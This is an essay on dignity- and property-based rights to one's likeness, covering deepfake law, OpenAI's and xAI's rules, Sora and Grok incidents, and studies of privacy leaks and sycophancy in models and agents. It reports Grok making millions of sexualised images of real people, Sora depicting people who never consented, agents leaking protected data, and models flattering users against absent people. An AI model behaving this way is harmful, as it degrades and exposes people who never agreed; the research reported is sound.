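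In 1899 California made it a crime to publish a portrait of a living person without written consent, unless the person held public office. Even officeholders could object to a caricature that reflected on their honour or "manhood". The state apparently never jailed a cartoonist, and it repealed the law in 1915. Civil courts could be just as restrictive. One actor stopped a newspaper from using his name and picture in a popularity contest, and in 1931 a California court let a woman sue over a film that accurately identified her as a former prostitute. This history is awkward because the judges in these civil cases relied on the same interest in controlling one's public image that Rothman wants to revive.

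Rothman would use the First Amendment to prevent such results. Lemley replies that the First Amendment alone would then be preventing them, and that it could restrain a property right equally well. He also thinks that claims of emotional harm are especially dangerous to speech, because the person suing usually wants to change what somebody else is saying. Sometimes the public is right to inflict the harm, as when people published the names of neo-Nazis marching in Charlottesville, which damaged the marchers' standing among their neighbours.

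Lemley's main complaint is that Rothman never defines a dignitary injury. This was fair in 2019. The next year, Rothman and Post proposed a "highly offensive" test, which partly answers the complaint, though *Falwell* shows why judges distrust such tests.

Lemley would base the right on false endorsement, as trademark law does. A person could stop others from falsely suggesting that she endorses a product, but would have no right against an accurate depiction, however unflattering. This rule is clear and protects much speech. It would not help the colleague, because nobody who watched her rant at a staff meeting would think she was endorsing a product. For altered images, including sexual ones, Lemley suggests the older claim of false light, but labeling the image as altered might defeat that claim.

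### An owner can censor too

The property-based conception has also suppressed speech. In *The Right of Publicity's Intellectual Property Turn*, Rothman (2019) lists claims that courts have allowed over a news broadcast, a political campaign advertisement, a comic book and a television docudrama. She argues that labeling the right of publicity as intellectual property widened the right and weakened the First Amendment's power to limit it. But the docudrama case arose under New York's privacy statute, so the property label can't explain all of these claims.

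Tushnet (2015), in *A Mask that Eats into the Face*, compares publicity law with defamation law. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has made it much harder for public figures to sue over damage to their reputations, but courts have placed few such limits on the right of publicity. Tushnet suggests that judges may give more weight to a celebrity's interest in getting paid than to the older interest in protecting a reputation.

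Tushnet also objects that courts protect pictures less than words. People generally accept that a biographer needs no consent, yet comic artists and game designers have lost cases over similar material. This argument is good for drawings, which people rarely mistake for evidence, but weaker for realistic video, which viewers may take as a record of something that happened.

A property rule might seem less restrictive than a dignity rule because a speaker can pay for permission. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit let college football players pursue publicity claims against Electronic Arts for using their likenesses in its games, and the company stopped making the games. Lemley thought it unworkable for thousands of athletes each to hold such a right. But at the time, the rules of college sport barred players from selling their permission. After those rules changed, the company paid thousands of players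 and released a new game in 2024.

Licensing of this sort works for a game that flatters the players it depicts, but not for criticism, because owners are least willing to sell to critics. While governor of California, Arnold Schwarzenegger brought a publicity claim over the sale of bobblehead dolls of him. The danger to criticism grows if the right can be transferred. A label that owned a singer's identity could license a cheerful film about her career and threaten to sue the makers of a documentary about how the label had treated her.

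### *Kohls v. Bonta*

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. It used an AI imitation of her voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video a parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. California's governor denounced the video and in September signed AB 2839, a law against deceptive election media. Kohls sued the same day.

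The law covered realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in an election. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Satire was exempt only if it was prominently labeled as manipulated.

Judge John Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. Because the law singled out speech by its subject and viewpoint, he applied strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that it has a compelling reason and has used the least restrictive means. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) accepts that the state had a compelling reason, since deepfakes can mislead voters, as robocalls imitating President Biden had tried to do in New Hampshire. But it finds the means far too broad. The law punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, not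 those that helped her. The compulsory notice would often have filled the screen, which "would kill the joke". At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the Harris video was illegal.

The injunction protects only Kohls and the other plaintiffs. California appealed in September 2025, but the arguments Kohls's lawyers describe concern a companion law about removing election deepfakes from platforms.

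The ruling leaves some room for identity rights. California wrote its law to protect voters and let almost any of them enforce it. Mendez thought a law limited to candidates who had suffered harm would be easier to defend, and he counted existing claims for defamation and invasion of privacy among the less restrictive alternatives. His reasoning therefore assumes that the person depicted can sue in some cases. The ruling does count against compulsory labels as a general solution for satire, although a satirist can still choose to add one, as Kohls did.

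The NO FAKES Act comes closer to what Mendez wanted, because it gives the main claim to the person depicted and exempts satire. Cruz's objection still has some force. The bill doesn't require harm, and a platform that had just received a complaint would usually be the first to decide whether a video is satire. The platform may owe damages if it wrongly leaves the video up, but it loses very little if it wrongly takes it down. A politician could therefore get a parody removed even though a court would have protected it. This is mainly a problem with removal on notice, and it would arise whether the underlying right protected dignity or property.

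### Is dignity too vague to apply?

In 2003, Ruth Macklin argued that medical ethics could drop the word "dignity" and lose nothing. She thought that people who appeal to dignity either mean something more precise, usually respect for a person's own choices, or are using a slogan in place of an argument. *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, from the President's Council on Bioethics, describes other cases in which she thought the word stood in for something else, such as a doctor's duty of confidentiality.

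In the law of identity, judges have appealed to dignity both to help a man whose face appeared in an advertisement and to stop Manuel Wackenheim from doing a job he wanted. A model told only to "respect dignity" could therefore refuse almost every request about a real person or almost none.

One reply is to name the specific wrongs. Sexualisation means showing an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. False attribution means making it appear that someone said or did something they did not. Degradation means presenting someone as contemptible or less than human. People can identify at least the first two without a theory of dignity, and legislators have already written statutes about them.

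Macklin could answer that the list of wrongs is now enough and the word "dignity" adds nothing to it. She would be partly right, but the word still helps explain why these wrongs belong together, since each lowers a person's standing among others. The philosopher Linda Barclay makes a related point about hospitals, where staff often treat patients as social inferiors. She argues that treating people with dignity differs from respecting their autonomy. A nurse could follow a patient's every instruction and still speak to him with contempt.

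Degradation is the vague item on the list, and satire is often meant to degrade. If degradation were enough by itself, Falwell should have won his case against Hustler. Degradation is a better reason to refuse when the target is a private person and the subject is not a matter of public concern.

### A president, a former husband and a neighbour

Suppose a user asks for a cartoon of the president as a toddler throwing toys at a map of the world. The president would hate it, and an 1899 California law might have made it a crime. But no one would believe he did what the cartoon shows, and its subject is how he uses power. Thomas Kadri argues that existing defences to publicity claims protect such works badly because they neglect the speaker's interest in taking part in public debate. A property rule that let the president charge for the cartoon would be even worse.

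Whether such a depiction is acceptable depends more on how realistic it is than on how rude it is. A photorealistic video of the president quietly admitting to a bribe is false attribution, and many viewers would believe it. Kohls's video was also realistic, at least in its voice, but its absurd script and its label made it fairly clear that it was a joke. A crude drawing of the president naked can be political comment, but a realistic sexual video of him would fall under the first wrong on the list, regardless of his office.

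A memoir raises a different problem because it may be entirely true. Suppose a woman wants help with a chapter about how her former husband's drinking ended their marriage. He is a private person, he hasn't agreed, and the chapter may well lower his standing, but she can't tell the story of her own life without him. In 2004, a Massachusetts court dismissed a claim by a former boyfriend of the writer Susanna Kaysen over intimate details in her memoir, on the ground that she was telling her own story and he was inextricably part of it.

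That reasoning better justifies including the drinking, which explains the divorce, than his medical records or an affair from before they met. It would not justify inventing a violent scene. An editor might suggest changing his name and leaving out unnecessary details, which would protect him without taking much away from her story.

The last user suspects a neighbour of stealing parcels and wants a fake recording of the neighbour confessing in his own voice. This would falsely attribute words to a private person and contribute to no public debate. The neighbour may be guilty, but the recording would still be fabricated evidence. The user can instead write a complaint that sets out what he saw, and the neighbour's wish not to be accused is no reason to refuse to help with it.

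The cartoon has to depict the president and the memoir has to discuss the husband, but a comedy sketch or a training exercise about parcel theft could use an invented thief. A user who insists on the neighbour's real name and voice, even with a label, presumably wants people to think of the neighbour as a thief.

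## Which conception do AI developers' rules follow?

Most requests like the one for the neighbour's fake confession never reach a court, so what happens to them depends first on the rules that AI developers write for their models and customers. For living people, those rules mostly follow the dignity-based conception, because they depend on the consent of the person depicted and apply whether or not she is famous or has lost money. OpenAI treated the dead differently in its video app Sora, eventually giving a veto to whoever controlled their estates. Written rules don't guarantee what a model will produce, and Sora and xAI's chatbot Grok both made pictures of people that their developers' rules prohibited.

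### OpenAI's instructions to its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can vary a system rule. The lower levels contain defaults, which users or operators (whom OpenAI calls developers) can change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the top two levels "hard rules" and describes the document as partly a target, since the models do not yet follow it perfectly. The rules discussed below come from the October 2025 text. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced an update that December, which added principles for users under eighteen.

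| Rule | Level | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect people's privacy** | Root | Nobody |
| **Respect creators and their intellectual property** | Root | Nobody |
| **No sexual content involving minors** | Root | Nobody |
| **No erotica or non-consensual sexual acts, except in contexts such as news or art** | System | OpenAI |
| **Speak only in a preset voice** | System | OpenAI |
| **No gratuitous abuse of individuals** | User | The operator or the user |

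The privacy rule covers information about people. A user who asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor should get her office line, but the model should refuse to give her mobile number, even if it is somewhere online. The mayor doesn't have to show that the number is worth anything. Fame reduces her protection, since the model may share what is generally public about a public figure. Pennsylvania's publicity statute, by contrast, protects only identities that have market value.

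This rule does little for the colleague in the humiliating video, for the same reason that a lawsuit over private facts would fail.

The rule on creators protects property in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's examples are a user who wants the full lyrics of a song and one who wants to get round a newspaper's paywall. The rule would protect the singer's old recordings, but for the benefit of their owner, who may be her label. It is less clear whether the rule protects her voice. A voice is not a creative work, but some courts class the right of publicity as intellectual property. If the rule covered her voice on that basis, the label's permission would be the one that mattered.

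The rule about preset voices makes the choice between the two conceptions partly academic. A model that can speak should use only the preset voice that the user or operator has selected, so it should not speak as the singer even if the label produces a signed contract. It should also refuse if the singer herself asks, though neither conception would require that refusal. Such a blunt rule is presumably attractive because nobody has to find out who has agreed to what.

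The rules on sexual content are strict. For adults, they forbid erotica and depictions of "non-consensual sexual activities", but that phrase refers to what the picture shows. A fake of the colleague posing happily in the nude shows nothing non-consensual, although she never agreed to it, so only the general ban on erotica would stop it. In 2025 OpenAI was considering relaxing that ban for adults. It said that if it did, it would draw a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes, but it put this in the document's commentary, which does not directly instruct the model.

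The rule against abuse fits the colleague's case best, and it is the weakest of the six. A model should avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals "unless explicitly instructed" otherwise. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks for jokes about himself. He is the target, so he can waive the protection. But the exception as written doesn't require the person giving the instruction to be the target, so the user who wants to mock his colleague could give it too, and she would have no say. A dignity-based rule would let people waive the protection only for themselves. The exception doesn't override other rules, so the model may still have to refuse the user's request. For example, under the rule against hateful content about protected groups, a model should refuse to help a pupil taunt a gay schoolmate.

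OpenAI also tells its models to assume that a user who uploads a file to be translated or reformatted has the rights and permissions to provide it, because the company's terms of use require users to respect other people's rights. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and wants a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, though nobody has asked the alumni. The assumption is reasonable for clerical work, and OpenAI limits the exception to material already in the file, so it would not cover an invented scene based on the colleague's photograph.

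### Rules for users

OpenAI addresses its main rule on likeness to users rather than to the model. The version of its *Usage policies* (2026) in force since 20 November 2026 prohibits using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The consent must come from the person depicted, and the rule mentions neither fame nor financial loss. OpenAI lists it under privacy, apart from its ban on infringing intellectual property. These features fit the dignity-based conception. But the policy does not mention withdrawing consent, or whether a ten-year-old contract counts as consent, so the singer and her label could each claim that it supports them.

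The words about authenticity narrow the rule considerably. A clearly labelled video of the colleague would probably not break it, because nobody would take the video for real. The video could still break OpenAI's separate bans on harassment and non-consensual intimate content, which don't depend on deception. Together, these rules are close to the distinction between sexual and other fakes in Kugler and Pace's survey.

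An earlier page, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), was stricter. It told users not to edit pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent". Read literally, this rule would stop someone from brightening a wedding photograph without the consent of everyone in it, though probably no one enforced it that way.

Other developers have set different limits. Google's December 2024 policy on generative AI prohibits impersonating anyone, living or dead, without disclosure and in order to deceive. This mainly protects the audience, and a disclaimer is enough to comply, as it was under New York's law on dead performers until 2025. Google prohibits non-consensual intimate images separately.

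xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibits violating a person's privacy or right of publicity, and also prohibits depicting people's likenesses pornographically. The first part borrows its content from the law, so it varies as much as the law does. If a label validly owned the singer's publicity rights in Tennessee, it could presumably make pictures of her without violating them.

### Checking that the speaker agrees

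A consent rule depends on the user's honesty unless the company checks. Voice-cloning services can easily check by asking the person to speak. In 2025 ElevenLabs, one of the largest, let users make a quick clone from a short recording if they declared that they had the right to copy the voice. For a higher-quality "professional" clone, the speaker had to read a text aloud from the screen, and software compared the reading with the uploaded recordings.

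The first procedure was more common in the industry. The American watchdog Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in early 2025 and found that four essentially took the user's word. Those four included ElevenLabs' quick version and a product from Lovo, the company the two voice actors had sued.

The reading test is a check against fraud, but it also helps the singer by making her permission hard to transfer. Her label may own a contract, but it still needs her to read the text aloud. However, she gives permission only once, before she has heard anything the clone will sing. The test also can't be used for people who have died. When ElevenLabs added the voices of Judy Garland and James Dean to its reading app in 2024, it made agreements with their estates.

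### Sora and the living

OpenAI released the Sora 2 video model on 30 September 2025, with an app for making and sharing short videos. To appear in a video, a user recorded herself from several angles and spoke aloud, and the app turned the recording into a "cameo", later renamed a "character". In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that only she would decide who could use her character, and that she could revoke access at any time. She could also see and delete every video that included it, even other people's drafts. The company said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not set up a character.

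This is revocable consent, one of the arrangements Rothman described for the singer. Nobody else could hold the controls, and a council clerk had the same controls as a film star.

The system did not always follow the rule. During the invite-only launch, users generated the likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in. Cranston went to his union, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. The joint statement that SAG-AFTRA (2025) issued with him, OpenAI and several talent agencies said that OpenAI had required people to opt in from the start and regretted these "unintentional generations". The statement described them as made "without consent or compensation", which covers both conceptions. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards. Cranston had the support of a union and two of Hollywood's biggest agencies, whereas a clerk in the same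 position would have had to rely on the button for reporting a video.

### Sora and the dead

Dead people had no such protection at first. The Public's Radio reported that users could make videos of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain or Malcolm X without anyone's consent. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her videos of him and wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want". George Carlin's daughter said she was getting daily emails about fakes of her father.

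OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in letting users depict historical figures, but that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to exclude those figures. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) noted that OpenAI did not explain what "recently" meant. Williams had been dead for eleven years, and his trust's ban on commercial use would last another fourteen.

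OpenAI made a further change in response to videos that depicted Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and stumbling through a speech. His daughter Bernice also asked people to stop. On 16 October, OpenAI and the King estate announced that the app would block videos of him. Gutierrez (2025) described this as a pause while the company strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. King died in 1968, so OpenAI had evidently dropped the "recently deceased" condition, at least for him.

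The company now said that "public figures and their families should ultimately have control" over their likenesses and "authorized representatives or estate owners" could ask it to exclude someone. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* pointed out that estates had to opt out and had no formal process for doing so.

OpenAI's reason, which concerns families and respect for the dead, follows the dignity conception, but its procedure follows the property conception by letting representatives and owners decide. A company that had bought a dead star's rights would qualify, while a daughter who had inherited nothing might not. Allen and Rothman make a similar complaint about state law.

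The free speech argument has some merit, because a satirist or a history teacher may have good reasons to depict a dead leader, and an estate could veto both. But OpenAI applied it backwards, since satire matters most when its target holds power, and the app was supposed to block living politicians. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, a commentary on the University of Miami law review's website, observes that celebrities stayed available as long as they were dead. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, offered an explanation that has less to do with principle. She told NPR that publicity and defamation laws vary by state and may not cover deepfakes, so a company may risk little by waiting until somebody complains.

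### Sora's last rules

In November 2025 the campaign group Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2, accusing the company of "reckless disregard" for product safety and for people's rights to their own likeness, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI kept the app running and relaxed some of its rules. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, let users turn photographs of friends and relatives into videos after attesting that the people in them had consented. The company said it applied stricter safeguards to these uploads than to characters, but a user could now vouch for another person's consent.

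The same page described an optional setting that restricted major changes to a character's appearance and kept it out of "embarrassing situations". In Post and Rothman's terms, the access controls protected a person's control over who used her character, and this setting protected her dignity.

| Person depicted | Whose permission counted? | Could anyone withdraw it? | Could an owner of the rights decide? |
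|---|---|---|---|
| **User with a character** | Her own | Yes, she could at any time | No |
| **Person in an uploaded photograph** | Her own, on the uploader's word | She could only report the video | No |
| **Dead public figure, at launch** | Nobody's | No | No |
| **Dead public figure, after October 2025** | Nobody's, until the estate objected | The estate could opt out | Yes |

None of these people or estates had to show a financial loss. Sora's rule for the dead therefore matched the property-based conception in letting an owner decide, but not in measuring the wrong by lost value.

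The new rules did not last long. OpenAI announced on 24 March that it would close Sora, AP (2026) reported. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for outside businesses that used the model. AP recalled the alarm that the app had raised in Hollywood, but the company's own reasons were to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora's closure is therefore poor evidence about whether its consent rules worked.

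### Grok

In late December 2025, the social network X gave its users a tool for editing pictures with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It worked on photographs other people had posted. Users typed requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes", as SpaceDaily reported, and Grok often posted the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in the tool rose sharply. Grok made more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

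The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and used an AI tool to help classify them. It found that 12,995, or 65 per cent, were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about three million sexualised images in eleven days. About 23,000 of these appeared to show children, an average of one every 41 seconds, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

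If the sample was random, chance alone would change the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The way CCDH counted images is a bigger problem. Its definition of a sexualized image included people in underwear or swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out that it did not examine the prompts. The estimate therefore combines altered photographs of real women with pictures of people who don't exist, so nobody can work out the number of victims from it. But even if only one image in ten showed a real person, that would be 300,000 images in eleven days.

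xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic likenesses. One could argue about whether a bikini counts, but it is hard to see how Grok could remove a stranger's clothes within the spirit of that rule. The rule told users what not to do, and the tool did it for them anyway.

The company first responded by restricting image editing to paying users on 9 January. Engadget remarked that this turned the problem into a premium feature. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated material still on the platform.

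### Governments and lawsuits

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. The EU agreed its ban on systems for making intimate fakes that May. Minnesota passed a similar law, which took effect on 1 August and allows the state to fine companies up to $500,000 for products that let users create such images, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI sued to stop the law, but a federal judge declined to suspend it while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Minnesota regulates the making of the image, as the EU does, contrary to Goodyear's advice.

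xAI has also gone to court against a user. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported in July that it had sued a man who used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children. Such a suit treats the pictures as the user's wrong.

Virginia and Oregon take the opposite view. On 23 November they sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was an unlawful trade practice. Both cases were unresolved on 2 December, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). The lawsuits allege that Grok had a mode designed to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). Virginia claims that SpaceX saw "a market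 opportunity for more profits" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). X responded with a long statement about protecting children.

Three teenagers in Tennessee have also sued, alleging that abusers took photographs of one girl from her school yearbook and a homecoming dance, used them to generate sexual images, and spread the images online.

### Why lost value misses most of the victims

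A conception based on lost market value would do little for the girl in the yearbook, because nobody was paying for her picture and there is no lawful market in sexual images of children from which a court could take a price. It would also do little for many of the adults. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes users working from ordinary photographs that people had posted online, and few people who post their holiday pictures have ever charged for them.

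The victims also included actors, musicians and politicians. An actress could at least name her usual fee, but using it as the measure would imply that she might have agreed, which was the German judges' objection in the *Herrenreiter* case.

A defender of the property-based conception could make a better argument by measuring the company's gain instead of the victim's loss. X's head of product boasted of record engagement in early January, and after 9 January the company reserved the editing tool for subscribers. A court could try to make the company give up what it had earned from the pictures, a measure like the one the users in *Fraley* proposed. But what the women received would then depend on how much the company had earned, and if the tool had lost money, the company would owe them nothing for the same pictures.

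A rule based on the depicted person's consent avoids both difficulties. It covers every real person whose photograph somebody alters, famous or not, and it allows Musk to create an image of himself in a bikini.

In their lawsuits, the states claim that the companies misled consumers, an argument that rests on neither conception. It mainly concerns people who relied on the companies' assurances, and a woman whose photograph a stranger altered may never have used Grok.

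## How do models treat people who are not in the conversation?

Grok generated images that undressed strangers even though xAI's policy prohibited it, so a developer's rules are weak evidence of how its models treat absent people. Experiments are better evidence, though hardly any researchers have designed theirs with the two conceptions of identity harm in mind. Many of the experiments concern private information, and most of those use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from.

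### Contextual integrity

*Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of patients who expect their doctor to see their medical records but would object if a bank's loan officer saw them. The records are the same, so classifying some facts as secret can't explain the difference. Nissenbaum's theory describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared.

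*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an absent third party. A recruiter asks an AI agent, a model that can use software such as email, to send a hiring manager an update on a job applicant. The agent finds the applicant's background check among the recruiter's files and includes it. Changing any one parameter of this information flow could make it proper.

| Parameter | In the example | A change that could make it proper |
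|---|---|---|
| **Sender** | The recruiter, through the agent | The applicant sends the record himself |
| **Recipient** | The hiring manager | The officer who ordered the check |
| **Subject** | The applicant | The hiring manager, asking about his own check |
| **Type of information** | A background check | The date of the interview |
| **Terms of transmission** | The recruiter's office holds it in confidence | The applicant has agreed to share it |

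The theory is closer to the dignity-based conception because price is not one of its five parameters, so the applicant does not have to show that anyone would pay for his background check. But the theory does not always require his consent, because the norms of a setting sometimes allow people to share information that its subject would rather keep private. It also fits disclosures better than fakes like the humiliating video, which reveals nothing about the colleague, although its maker took her photograph from where she had posted it and used it in a way she would not have expected.

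### What agents reveal

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, compared what models say about sharing personal information with what they do. They collected 493 examples of improper sharing from American privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups and online participants. GPT-4 turned each example into a short story and then into a simulated task in which an agent read emails, calendars or notes. The researchers stopped each simulation before its last step and had the model under test write the final email or post. They also asked each model whether sharing the information would be acceptable.

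GPT-4 answered about 98 per cent of these questions correctly but leaked the information in 26 per cent of the tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet answered almost all of them correctly but leaked it in 38 per cent. Telling the models to protect privacy lowered both leakage rates by less than two percentage points.

The gap is real but somewhat less impressive than it looks. The correct answer to every question was "no", so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 per cent without understanding any of the norms. The researchers also chose cases likely to cause leaks, so a quarter is not the leak rate in ordinary use. Still, GPT-4 often sent information that it had said nobody should send, and a test made up only of questions would have missed this.

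Most later tests have evaluated agents carrying out tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) points out that one of them, AgentDAM (2025), counted any use of the sensitive data as a leak, regardless of who received it, so it measured how sparingly agents used data more than whether they respected contextual integrity. *CI-Work* (2026) gave agents office tasks and found violations in 16 per cent of cases for DeepSeek-R1, the lowest rate, and 51 per cent for Grok-3, the highest. Agents that passed on more of the information a task needed also tended to leak more of the information it didn't need.

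Guo and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in twelve combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The 936 tasks used simulated versions of applications such as Gmail and Slack, filled with data about invented people. The agents were never asked for the protected information and never needed it. Every agent completed more than 93 per cent of the tasks, but the share of tasks in which they leaked protected information ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5 leaked more often, in 43.6 per cent of tasks, when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code.

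These rates are useful for comparing agents but are weak evidence of how often leaks happen in real offices, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked. They also worded the instructions to invite leaks, for example by asking for a briefing that readers could follow without other documents.

On average, the agents leaked 85 per cent of the personal preferences they were supposed to protect and 77 per cent of the booking details, but only 17 per cent of the credit card details. They also leaked medical information relatively rarely. Since a diagnosis has no obvious market price, models probably protect the kinds of information that people conventionally call sensitive, rather than whatever is worth money. That leaves an absent person exposed when the harm from a leak depends on the setting. Of the laws the researchers checked, agents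 most often broke the one on education records, which covers a student's past performance.

PrivacyLens and AgentCIScope don't directly show whether agents protect absent people less well than users, because their main leakage rates combine leaks about users with leaks about other people. In the main example in PrivacyLens, an agent exposes its own user, John, by telling his manager that he is looking for another job.

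### Taking the user's side

A model can also treat an absent person badly by believing everything the user says about them. Researchers call it "sycophancy" when a model agrees with or flatters its user too much. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, extends the idea to social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive preservation of the user's "face". Face, a term from Erving Goffman, on whom Goodyear also drew, is roughly the self-image a person wants others to accept. In a dispute, a model may protect the user's face and damage the other person's.

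Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Across 11,587 prompts, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where readers had judged the writer at fault, and the models still took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

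The same team ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Compared with criticism, support reduced participants' willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28 and 21 per cent in the imagined disputes and by 10 per cent in the real ones. In messages they wrote to the other person, three quarters of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read support.

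The supportive replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about how that person saw the dispute, which may partly explain the effect. Participants still rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the same model again, but such ratings leave out the absent person, who is also harmed by bad advice.

The experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition, so they do not show that people who consult an AI system become less willing to apologise than people who consult nobody. For the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's account. Some participants may have done nothing wrong, in which case their reluctance to apologise was reasonable.

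A better way to detect favouritism is to ask a model about the same dispute from each side. In one pair of prompts, a fifteen-year-old asks whether it was wrong to be angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A sycophantic model tells each of them that they are not at fault, so its verdict depends on who is asking rather than on who was right.

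In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 such pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested each model through its consumer website and its API, the connection that software developers use. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82 per cent of pairs through the API and 43 per cent on the website. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would clear both parties in 25 per cent of pairs.

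DeepSeek's result on this measure was an exception, because consumer versions were generally more sycophantic than the API versions. This pattern matters for the rest of the evidence because 96 per cent of 113 sycophancy studies mainly used APIs, according to a review cited by Klem and Peters. Their own test of paired disputes has a different weakness, which is that the model had to give a one-word verdict and so could not say that both people had behaved a little badly.

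Long conversations may make the problem worse. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) found that models giving advice about romantic relationships endorsed the user's moral position more as the conversation went on, though Gemini 3 Flash changed much less than GPT-5 Mini.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that developers cause sycophancy by training models to satisfy users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. SmolLM3, a small open model, validated the views of 5 per cent of at-fault Reddit posters before its developers trained it on example answers, and 62 per cent afterwards. Later training on preferences between answers lowered the share to 52 per cent. Results from one small model aren't conclusive, but the examples that developers choose may matter as much as users' ratings.

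Models are sometimes more generous to absent people than human advisers are. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-4.1-nano, with the highest-rated human replies to 11,565 online posts. Where the human community advised leaving a partner, the models tended to recommend communication and working through problems. That may be bad advice for a user whose partner mistreats them. A model can give weight to an absent person's interests without always giving that person the benefit of the doubt.

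None of these studies counts text that a model writes for its user to send. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists collaboration "with one-sided narratives about absent third parties" as a form of sycophancy but explicitly excludes text written on the user's behalf. An unfair complaint about a manager that a model drafts and the user signs would not count, even though it could get the manager fired.

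Applying the two conceptions to these disputes is an inference, because a model that takes the user's side has not used anyone's name or face without permission. But the mother who went out for drinks has her standing with her child at stake, which the property-based conception does not cover.

### Pictures of real people

In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen text-to-image systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4. They treated celebrities' faces as one kind of intellectual property, alongside cartoon characters and company logos. In March 2026 they gave each system 1,809 prompts about 201 subjects, 46 of them celebrities.

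The three systems that anyone can download and run refused none of the prompts. Stability AI's commercial systems refused about 1 per cent, and Amazon's Titan refused about half. Two Amazon systems and one from Runway refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or a fictional character. Most systems refused far less often when the prompt described the subject without naming it.

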